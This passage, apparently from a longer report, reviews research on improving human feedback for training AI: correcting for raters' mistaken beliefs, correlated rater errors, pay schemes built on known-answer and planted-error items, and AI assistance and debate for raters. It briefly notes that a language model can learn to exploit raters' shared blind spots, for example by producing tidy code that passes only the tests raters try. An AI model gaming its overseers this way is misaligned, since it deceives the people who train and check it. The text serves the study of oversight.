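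One more patch can remove it. Patch C is untidy and underpays everyone by a pound, which Priya notices on the first payslip. She gives it −4, so f = −4, and the first equation then gives t = 1. The developer can work out that patch A is worth 1 − 4 = −3 by Priya's standards, although Priya never found its fault. If the developer had already known from another source that a fault lowers a patch's value four times as much as tidiness raises it, Priya's rating of patch A would have been enough.

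In general, we can recover the true values if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations that raters believed they saw. Patch A's real features (1, 1) equal its believed features (1, 0.2) plus 0.8 times patch C's (0, 1), so its true value is 0.2 + 0.8 × (−4) = −3, as before.

The method fails if Priya never suspects a fault in anything she is shown, because f is then always multiplied by zero. Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which an evaluator overlooks a security vulnerability in some code, so her feedback is compatible with values that reward vulnerabilities. Adding a piece of code whose vulnerability she recognises solves the problem, even if she still misses the first one. A developer can therefore learn something from raters who miss many faults, if they sometimes recognise faults of the same kind.

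The main difficulty is that the developer must know both sets of features. Using λ for patch A requires knowing that the patch underpays people, which was impractical to check. Lang and Forré suggest taking λ from the internal workings of a very capable AI model. For ε they suggest, among other options, prompting the same model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and weaker version of it. They present these ideas as preliminary and have not tested them. A developer could also ask Priya how likely she thinks a fault is.

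The estimate of her beliefs need not be perfect. If the developer assumed that she saw a 10% chance of a fault in patch A when she saw a 20% chance, it would value the patch at −3.4 instead of −3. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors about values. They also tested correcting for beliefs in four simulated cases, where they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings had left the values ambiguous.

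### Why more raters may not help

If raters' mistakes are independent, a developer with thousands of raters doesn't need to model their beliefs, because the mistakes will cancel out. When three raters in ten run patch A and the rest toss coins, as in the earlier example, a majority of 25 raters is right 94% of the time and a majority of 101 more than 99%. If the rest instead judge by appearance, they make the same mistake, so a majority of 25 is right only 2% of the time, and adding raters makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

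Wen and colleagues' programming data suggest that real raters share many of their errors. Raters' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If raters had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two raters would have been only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, since it would have come entirely from each rater's correlation with the truth. The excess must come from programs that misled many raters in the same direction, as one would expect if the raters all relied on a few simple tests.

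These correlations also show how much averaging could achieve. If each rater has a correlation of a with the truth and c with every other rater, the average of n raters has a correlation with the truth of

a√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If raters' errors were independent, using nine raters would raise the correlation from 0.49 to 0.86, and a large enough crowd would bring it close to 1. When c is 0.63, nine raters raise it only to 0.60, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 0.62.

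Shared errors also do more harm in training than random ones, because a language model can learn to exploit them, for example by writing tidy code or passing the two tests that everyone tries. A second rater therefore adds most if she works differently from the first, for example by running the patch on awkward amounts while the first reads the code. Paying both raters to agree would encourage them to judge by appearance, since that is the easiest thing to agree on. The betting scheme that Camara and colleagues propose, by contrast, is designed to remove shared errors.

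## Paying raters for accuracy on items with known answers

A developer can give raters a reason to run the patch by paying them more when they are right. It mixes known-answer items, whose correct answers it has already worked out, into the ordinary work and pays a bonus for each one a rater judges correctly. Because raters can't tell which items count towards the bonus, they have a reason to take the same care over all of them.

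### When checking pays for itself

Let s be the probability that an item has a known answer, B the bonus for judging it correctly, and c what checking costs the rater. Her accuracy is a₀ if she only glances at an item and a₁ if she checks it. On average, each item then brings her

glancing: s × B × a₀
checking: s × B × a₁ − c

so she does better by checking when

s × B × (a₁ − a₀) > c

Suppose that checking an item costs a rater $6 and raises her accuracy from 60% to 90%, and that one item in ten has a known answer. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for each known-answer item she gets right must be at least 6 / (0.1 × 0.3) = $200. A rater who checks then expects a bonus of 0.1 × 0.9 × $200 = $18 per item. This is $12 more than checking costs her, because she could expect $12 per item without checking. The developer can recover the $12 by lowering her fixed pay. If she used to earn $15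 per item without checking, it could pay her $3 plus the bonus, and she would still have $15 on average after the cost of checking.

Using fewer known-answer items doesn't reduce the expected bonus payment. If only one item in a hundred has a known answer, the bonus rises to $2,000 and the expected payment stays at $18. The developer has fewer answers to prepare, but a rater who judges fifty items probably won't see any with a known answer, and she may stop believing in the bonus.

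Whether the rater checks depends on how much accuracy she expects to gain. If her answers at a glance are right 60% of the time but she thinks the figure is 85%, she expects to gain only five percentage points by checking, and the bonus would have to be $1,200 to make checking worthwhile. Showing her her results on earlier known-answer items could correct this overconfidence for less money than raising the bonus. The expected gain is also tiny if an AI assistant that is nearly always right has already given her an answer.

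If she earns an hourly wage, the only downside of checking is the tedium. If she would need $1 to make up for that, a bonus of about $33 is enough.

### More effort for the same money

The calculation above assumes a flat bonus for a right answer. The developer could instead ask raters for a probability and pay them by a proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, ask which proper rule rewards effort most when no single payment may exceed a fixed cap. Without the cap, no rule would be best, because doubling every payment doubles the reward for effort.

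Suppose a rater is 60% sure that a patch is sound, and checking it will leave her either 90% sure that it is sound or 90% sure that it is faulty. Her beliefs after checking must average 60%, so the probabilities of these two outcomes are 62.5% and 37.5%. Under the quadratic rule, checking raises her expected payment by the variance of these later beliefs, which is (0.9 − 0.6) × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.15 of the cap.

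Li and colleagues prove that the best rule offers the rater a choice between two bets with equal expected pay before she checks. In this example, the rule pays the full cap if she correctly calls the patch faulty and two-thirds of the cap if she correctly calls it sound. Before checking, she expects 40% of the cap from either bet. Checking raises her expected pay to 71.25% of the cap, a gain of 31.25 percentage points, which is about twice the gain under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues call such rules V-shaped because a graph of expected pay against the rater's belief forms a V, with its lowest point at her initial belief.

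With one item in ten scored and a checking cost of $6, the three rules compare as follows:

| Payment rule | Cap needed on a known-answer item | Expected payment per item if she checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $400 | $36.40 |
| Flat bonus for a right answer | $200 | $18.00 |
| V-shaped | $192 | $13.68 |

The V-shaped rule saves money because it pays less for the answer a rater would have guessed anyway. The designer needs to know the belief raters start from to set the rule, but not what they might learn by checking. Li and colleagues show that estimating this belief from a sample is good enough. For code patches, the designer could use the share of earlier patches that proved sound. The rule works less well when raters start from different beliefs. For example, it gives a rater no reason to check a patch if she is already 95% sure that it is sound and nothing she could find would bring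 her below 60%.

The quadratic rule can be used without knowing the rater's starting belief. If the best rule would make checking worth a fraction k of the cap, the quadratic rule makes it worth at least k² of the cap. That guarantee is small when k is small, but Li and colleagues prove that no rule chosen without knowing the starting belief can guarantee more than 32 times as much.

Li and colleagues' results also apply to rubrics. Suppose that a rubric has ten yes-or-no requirements, that the rater starts at 50% on each, and that a careful reading has a one-in-ten chance of settling each one. If the developer scores all ten and averages the results, reading carefully is worth 5% of the cap. If the rater instead chooses, after reading, the one requirement on which the developer will score her, it is worth 33%, because she has a 65% chance of having settled at least one. If reading costs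 her $6 and the developer scores every item, the necessary cap falls from $120 to about $18. But this assumes that she either reads for all ten requirements or doesn't read at all. A rater who could investigate requirements one at a time would settle the easiest and stop. Li and colleagues point to later work by Hartline and others that deals with this by making the rater get several requirements right.

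Testing a patch also takes several steps. Priya might try one amount, then another, and each clean result makes her more confident that the patch is sound and less inclined to continue. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) analyses this gradual learning. Late in testing, only a large reward for correctly reporting a fault would keep her going. But if she strongly suspected a fault at the start, the same reward would tempt her to report one immediately. The paper proves that, for three simple patterns of learning, a single scoring rule fixed in advance can still sustain as much effort as any contract that changes as she works.

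### Rules that raters misread

These results assume that raters care only about average pay, but many people prefer a certain sum to a gamble that pays more on average. Suppose a rater would accept as little as 38% of the stake instead of tossing a coin for all of it. If she is 80% sure that a patch is sound, the standard exponential model of risk aversion implies that her best report under the quadratic rule is about 72%. Reporting closer to 50% slightly lowers her average pay but makes it vary less.

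*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) adjusts the payments so that honesty is best for someone with a given dislike of risk, then looks for the rule that most rewards gathering information while staying within the payment limits. The designer has to know how much the rater dislikes risk, which varies from rater to rater.

The binarized scoring rule doesn't require raters to be risk-neutral, because it rewards them with a chance of winning a fixed prize. A report that scores 0.84 on the quadratic rule gives the rater an 84% chance of the prize. Anyone who wants the prize should maximize that chance, whatever their attitude to risk.

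In practice, people often fail to report truthfully under this rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on people who already knew the true probability, so any other report was an error. In the working-paper version, more than 40% of reports were wrong when participants had full information about the incentives. Only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. False reports leaned towards the middle of the scale, and people were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the figures on incentives. When participants chose directly among the payoffs instead of reporting a belief, most still did not pick the option that is best in theory. This suggests that they misread the incentives rather than trying to deceive anyone. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the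 pull towards the centre, but it uses the original data, so it checks the analysis, not whether other people behave the same way.

A developer could therefore tell raters that honest answers pay best and show the formula only to those who ask. Or it could use the flat bonus, which anyone can understand. In the example above, the flat bonus costs $4.32 more per item than the V-shaped rule, which seems worth paying to avoid confusing raters.

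### Paying for a record over many items

A developer can also judge a rater's record as a whole. Suppose a rater does 200 items, 20 of them with known answers, and earns a single bonus if she gets at least 16 of the 20 right. She has a 96% chance of earning it if she checks everything and is right 90% of the time, but a 5% chance if she only glances at the items and is right 60% of the time.

Checking all 200 items costs her $1,200. A bonus of about $1,325 would make that as attractive as checking none. But with that bonus she would do better by checking seven items in eight, which would save her about $150 and still give her an 87% chance of passing. The bonus must be about $2,500 to make checking every item her best plan.

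Twenty separate bonuses of $200 give her the same incentive to check the last item, but her pay would typically vary by about $270 around its average, compared with about $510 under the single bonus. A rater who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept the single bonus.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for preference data. In their model, each rater chooses a level of commitment, η (eta), the share of items she judges carefully, and answers the rest at random. The company cannot see η, and it usually has no correct answers to check her judgements against, because careful people may prefer different outputs.

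One option is to have an expert judge some of the same items and count how often the two agree. The probability of agreement is

1/2 + c̄ × η/2

where c̄ measures how strongly careful raters and the expert lean the same way. If 70% of careful people, experts included, would prefer the same answer on every item, c̄ is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully committed rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a coin-tosser 50%. Telling them apart takes many items. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, it took 100 to 500, even on optimistic assumptions. For a rater who judges 1,000 items a week, they conclude, a company that could afford so many expert checks might as well have the experts do the rating.

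They propose showing the rater some items twice and counting how often she repeats her answer. If δ is the probability that even a careful rater answers at random the second time, the probability of a match is

1/2 + (1 − δ) × η/2

With δ at 2%, the fully committed rater matches herself 99% of the time, while the coin-tosser still does so 50% of the time. Differences in taste between raters no longer matter, because the company compares each rater only with herself.

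Paying for consistency works well against random guessing, but raters who cannot judge an output seldom guess at random. Priya would choose the tidy patch both times and get a perfect score without running either patch. A rater who always picks the shorter answer would do equally well. Paying for consistency could therefore strengthen the habits that cause raters to make the same errors.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then work out how much the company loses through not seeing η. The ideal is a company that observes η directly and pays for it. With n monitored items, the loss compared with that ideal shrinks in proportion to

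single bonus for passing: 1 / √(I × n × log n)
pay in proportion to the average result: 1 / (I × n)

Here I = c²/(1 − c²η²) measures how much each item reveals about η, where c is either c̄ or 1 − δ. Going from 25 monitored items to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.4 with the single bonus and by a factor of four with proportional pay. No contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay does. The loss shrinks more slowly with the single bonus because, as the test becomes more precise, the rater can safely reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark.

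Better monitoring matters even more than the form of the contract. At η = 0.9, I is about 0.026 for the expert comparison above and 4.3 for repeated items, so under proportional pay the company would need about 165 times as many expert comparisons as repeated items to do equally well.

All of this loss comes from raters' dislike of risk. If a rater cares only about average pay, proportional pay reaches the ideal with a single monitored item. Whether or not she dislikes risk, the company must know how burdensome she finds effort to set her contract.

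### Choosing known-answer items when tastes differ

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend this analysis to known-answer items, which they call golden questions. In one version of their model, the rater's commitment θ (theta) multiplies the difference between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−θ(r(A) − r(B)))]

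If answer A leads by two points, a fully committed rater (θ = 1) chooses it 88% of the time, a half-committed one 73%, and an uncommitted one 50%. The company estimates θ as the value that makes the rater's answers to the golden questions most probable, and pays a bonus if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The company's loss shrinks at the same slow rate as under the single bonus above.

They draw two criteria for golden questions from the model. Careful people should agree on the answer, because a wrong answer is not evidence of low effort if careful people split 50–50 on the question. The question should also look like the others, so that raters cannot recognize it and be careful only on golden questions. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because raters can identify and exploit a small set more easily. The company can find these questions by running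 a reward model over its items and choosing those where the predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the 10% of items it was most certain about.

One experiment tested two kinds of golden question, meaning a question with a known answer, on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Each rater judged which answer was safer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The golden questions looked like the other seven for 45 of the raters, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with a note giving the answer to select.

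| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, raters who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Said which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, by 11.1 points compared with 7.0, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment shows how well golden questions identify careful raters, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

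The selection method would also work badly for difficult outputs, because the items on which a reward model is most certain are usually those that people can judge at a glance. If glancing gives 95% accuracy on the golden questions and checking gives 97%, the bonus in the first example would have to rise from $200 to $3,000. A reward model trained on ratings from people who judge by appearance would make the problem worse. It would favour patch A over patch B with high confidence, the developer would record A as the known answer, and a rater who ran both patches and correctly chose B would lose her bonus.

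For difficult work, the developer needs items that look fine at a glance but have a fault it can prove. It can make them by altering sound work. For example, an engineer could tidy up patch B and replace its exact decimal arithmetic with Python's rounding function. She would then know the answer for certain, because she planted the fault herself. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work by Oleson and others that used controlled changes of this kind to produce known-answer items on a large scale. The developer also needs to vary the faults, because raters who see only rounding faults will learn to test only for rounding. It must also include tidy patches that are sound, or raters will learn to reject anything tidy.

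### More time or more understanding

Early experiments on paying online workers for better work gave conflicting results. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) discusses a 2009 study in which Mason and Watts varied pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate did not motivate them more.

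Ho and colleagues first asked 1,000 workers to find 20 spelling errors planted in an article. Everyone earned a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who received the extra dollar unconditionally did just as well, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of 97 cents for those who had to earn the bonus.

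The unconditional dollar improved the work, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that workers feared rejection, which would have cost them their pay and damaged their rating on the site, so they took more care when more money was at risk. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single error, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. Mason and Watts had given their workers extra instructions, which may have made clear how good the work had to be.

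The size and terms of the bonus also affected how many errors workers found. Five cents had little effect, and above that, workers found about 1.4 more errors for each extra dollar. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the errors that others found improved their work, but requiring 100% did not, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" errors found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others found, although 25% of 20 errors is also five. Workers in the 25% group didn't know how many errors there were, so they may have kept looking to be safe.

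Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks:

| Task | Effect of a $1 bonus for accuracy | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling errors | 1.3 more found, out of 20 | Yes, by 0.42 errors a minute |
| Spotting differences between pictures | More correct than under any other payment | Yes, by 0.17 pairs a minute |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear effect; accuracy was already 95.2% | No |
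| Writing down heavily accented speech | No clear effect; accuracy was 75.4% | No |

Workers had little room to improve at copying handwriting. They had plenty of room to improve at transcribing accented speech, but for more than 80% of the words, offering a bonus barely changed the share of workers who got the word right. Ho and colleagues suggest that ability may have been the limit. If so, a₁ was no higher than a₀ in the condition for checking, and no bonus could have been large enough.

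One recommendation is to run a small trial at fixed pay to see whether raters who take longer are more accurate, and to offer a bonus only if they are. This could mislead a developer whose raters judge code patches by reading them. Another ten minutes of reading might not improve their accuracy, and the developer would conclude that effort doesn't help, even though running the patch would have shown whether it worked. The developer should therefore tell some raters in the trial to run the code.

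A dollar is a small incentive, and larger sums might achieve more. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some students could earn a bonus of up to $1.30, and others up to $130, more than a month's income. The tasks were short reasoning problems that people commonly get wrong. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Students had to say how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. The answer is about 8%, but most people say far more.

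The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, but error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. Performance improved significantly on only one of six types of problem, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Problems of that type were trick questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. On the other five types, the data rule out improvements larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. A group of 68 economists and students of experimental economics had predicted a 25% improvement from introducing the standard bonus and another 25% from raising it a hundredfold.

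Money can make people pause, which helps them answer trick questions. The cancer problem, however, requires a method, and students who didn't know it could think for longer without finding it. They were also working alone in a laboratory, whereas a rater can often look things up. But looking things up isn't always enough. Skilled non-experts answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, could search the web and earn a bonus for correct answers, but they still got most of the questions wrong.

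Raters of AI outputs have also missed errors despite being paid for accuracy. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues' raters earned more for correct verdicts but still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' study also failed, perhaps partly because only the most accurate tenth of raters received it. A rater of average accuracy could work much harder and still have little chance of earning it. But a better-designed bonus would not have taught raters the rules they needed to catch the conceptual errors.

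### What a bonus can do for Marta

Marta cannot judge code, so a bonus for being right gives her no reason to run the patch, but it can encourage her to admit that she doesn't know. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a scheme by Shah and Zhou that uses known-answer items to reward people for answering only when they are confident. In a simple version, a rater earns $200 for a right answer on a known-answer item, nothing for a wrong one, and $150 for skipping it. Answering then earns more on average than skipping only if she is more than 75% sure, so Marta, at 50%, will skip. Unlike the threshold under the fixed skip payment discussed earlier, this one doesn't depend on how much effort a glance takes her.

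But the skip payment also gives Priya an alternative to checking. If one item in ten has a known answer, skipping earns her $15 per item on average. Checking earns her $18 less the $6 it costs, or $12, so she will skip too. The developer has to more than double the payments, to over $400 for a right answer and $300 for a skip, to make checking the better choice again. Otherwise raters will honestly report that they don't know, and the developer will get no judgements from them.

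The developer can also use known-answer items to decide which raters to keep. Someone guessing between two answers on each item has about a one in 170 chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right, so a single test removes nearly everyone who is guessing. High pay for those who pass can then attract people who already have the skill. If hardly anyone passes, the developer knows it needs to recruit elsewhere or change the task.

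Finally, pay can give Marta a reason to learn. Suppose a programming course would cost her $600 in time and fees, and that afterwards she could reach 90% accuracy by spending $6 on each check. If one item in ten has a known answer, and she gets a $200 bonus for judging it correctly, improving from 50% to 90% would earn her an average of $8 more per item, or $2 after the cost of checking. She would have to judge 300 items to recover the cost of the course. She might well take the course if she had a secure contract for several thousand items, but few raters have that kind of security, as Katya found at Mercor.

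## AI assistance: cheaper understanding and a weaker reason to check

A programming course would cost Marta $600, but an AI assistant could run both patches and show her the missing penny within a minute. The assistant can be wrong, though, and Marta may not be able to tell. Priya could check by running the patch herself, but she has little reason to if the assistant is nearly always right.

### What the rater sees

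Assistance comes in several forms. A critique lists possible faults in an output. An evidence display shows quotations, search results or test results and leaves the rater to draw the conclusion. A verdict gives the rater the answer, often with reasoning and a confidence figure. In a debate, two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared nine versions of AI assistance. Raters judged whether a single sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate, and the study treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the truth. The assistant was an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned to a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure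 of the assistant's confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while the average rater, working alone, judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone. The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

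Separate groups of about 70 raters then saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters did as follows:

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

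The 45% follows from the other figures in the last row. Raters who saw the verdict and its reasoning did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI can quote useful sources even when its conclusion is wrong. If these rates held elsewhere, showing the verdict would be the better choice only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time.

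Raters took longer with every form of assistance than without it, so they gained a better understanding but did somewhat more work.

The benefit also shrank with practice. Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when raters with quotations judged the hard sentences by majority vote, but many of these raters had done the task before. In a later round with practised raters, accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations, so practice probably explains part of the earlier rise. Showing practised raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

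Critiques have a similar limit. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. In one version, raters who reached 80% accuracy earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Among raters with no assistance, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than that on the same sentences, with or without the bonus.

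### Twenty minutes of research

More time might have helped those raters resist a wrong verdict. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes for each of 48 two-choice questions on surgery, two areas of law, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They earned $17.50 a question. Participants read an answer and its reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then did research online.

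GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants scored 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer unread. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Those two scores show that some people could answer these questions well with a search engine and 20 minutes, but a group of ten is too small to show that people do better without help.

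After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and participants may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one. Priya could similarly confirm that patch A runs, that its comments are accurate and that it rounds £12.304 correctly, and become more confident that it is sound.

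Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had generated to help people check its answer, and they scored 73%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert. Later participants could also earn $15 for each correct answer, and they scored 74% to 75%, compared with 72% to 74% for earlier participants. The instructions changed at the same time, so even that small difference may not be due to the money.

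In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people freely questioned an older OpenAI model. Each person had four questions, exactly one of which the model had answered wrongly beforehand. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. In 20 of those, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Newer models contradict themselves less, so this kind of questioning will probably expose fewer of their errors.

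### One adviser or two

Half of the 192 participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Debate builds on this idea of presenting arguments for both answers. Its supporters hope that a false case is harder to defend than to expose when the debaters are equally able.

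Two recent trials compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, judged claims about the disease. The AI debaters cited sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with the single adviser.

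Much of the difference came from people who had been right at the start. When a lone adviser argued against a correct judge, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates. Under the quadratic rule, with pay from 0 to 1, their stated confidence would have earned them an average of 0.77 after a debate and 0.67 after a session with one adviser, while always answering 50% would have earned 0.75.

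The newer trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants in five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of short debates on little-known topics in science and technology. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate result looks larger than it is because the debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The debate group could therefore gain nearly nine points just by becoming unsure and guessing, whereas the single-adviser group, which started at 51%, could not improve this way.

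Judges were more often right when they were confident, though. Across the debate conditions that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of verdicts from judges who were at least 75% confident. A developer could ask judges how confident they are after a debate and send the items they are unsure about to somebody else.

Debaters need to give the judge something to check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story while debaters quoted passages from it. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% with one human adviser. With the AI models available then, they were right 78% of the time with debaters and 80% with one adviser. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

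A lone adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline. Real assistants are right far more often, so a rater who defers to a good one will be right more often. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which people using such a method did better than people who only saw a modern model's preferred answer and its reasons.

### Paying for accuracy when the AI is nearly always right

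As assistants improve, deferring to them becomes both more accurate and more tempting. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a rater who receives an AI's answer and can correct it before submitting. The AI is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses an effort level e between 0, which means submitting the answer as it stands, and 1. Effort costs her c(e), and if the AI is wrong, she corrects the mistake with probability q(e). The submitted answer is then right with probability

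1 − p + p × q(e)

Her effort affects only the last term, which shrinks as the AI improves.

Take the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and suppose the developer pays R for each correct answer. The rater expects

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

A little more effort raises this as long as Rp is greater than e, so she chooses e = Rp. To hold her effort at 0.5, the developer must therefore pay R = 0.5/p, which is 5 when the AI errs once in ten tasks and 500 when it errs once in a thousand. The effort costs her 0.125 in both cases. Nearly all of the 500 is payment for passing on answers the AI had already got right.

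Yin and colleagues prove two general results about this. The first covers linear pay, where each correct answer adds a fixed amount. Linear pay includes bonuses on randomly chosen known-answer items. If the rater cares only about average pay, the developer must pay an average of at least C/p per task to sustain a given level of effort, where C is a constant that depends on that level. This result extends earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, who called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

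The second result covers any payment that depends only on accuracy and never falls when one more answer is right, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. For a rater who cares only about average pay, the lower limit is now C × log(1/p), with a different constant. It still grows without bound as p approaches zero, but much more slowly, since each tenfold fall in p adds the same amount. Raters who value each extra dollar less than the last need even larger payments.

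Both results assume that pay cannot be negative. If it could, the developer could fine the rater 500 for each error she lets through. At p = 0.001 and effort of 0.5, she would lose only 0.25 per task on average, and the developer could add that to her base pay. But few raters would take a job that fines them 500 for one missed error and pays less than 1 for an ordinary task.

The proof of the second result also assumes that a single payment rule has to work at every value of p. A developer that knew p was 0.001 could instead pay the rater a bonus of about 824 for each batch of 1,000 tasks she completed without an error. She would again choose effort of 0.5, and the bonus would cost only about 0.50 per task on average. But she would lose the whole bonus 39% of the time, and the developer would need the correct answers to all 1,000 tasks, in which case it would hardly need the rater.

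### Planting errors in the AI's answers

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy they call sentinel tasks. On a random share ρ (rho) of tasks, the developer deliberately shows the rater a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus b if she corrects it. A rater who copies a good AI can pass most ordinary known-answer items but will always fail sentinel tasks.

In the simple case, the rater's expected net payoff from effort e is now ρbe − e²/2, so she chooses e = ρb. With planted errors on 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever p is. The bonuses cost 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task on average.

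| How often the AI errs | Reward needed per correct answer | Average reward per task | Average bonus per task with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

Planted errors make it affordable to pay raters for effort, but each real error caught still costs more as the AI improves. When the AI errs once in 1,000 tasks, the developer pays about 250 in bonuses for those tasks, and the rater has an even chance of catching the one real error. Each real error caught therefore costs roughly 500, plus the cost of preparing the planted ones. That may be worth paying to catch an error in a drug dose but not one in a film summary.

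The scheme works only if raters cannot spot the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest two sources for these errors. The developer can reuse mistakes that the AI made in the past and that somebody corrected, which look natural but are limited in supply. The developer can also alter correct answers, as it might for ordinary known-answer items, but this may produce errors of a kind the AI would never make.

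If raters can recognise some planted errors, they have less incentive to check the remaining tasks, but they still have some. If they think an ordinary-looking task has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, their effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can spot every sentinel immediately, they will work on those and copy the AI on the rest. Planted errors can be easier to correct than real ones without weakening the incentive, as long as finding them takes the same careful reading. In proofreading, for example, most of the work is finding the mistake.

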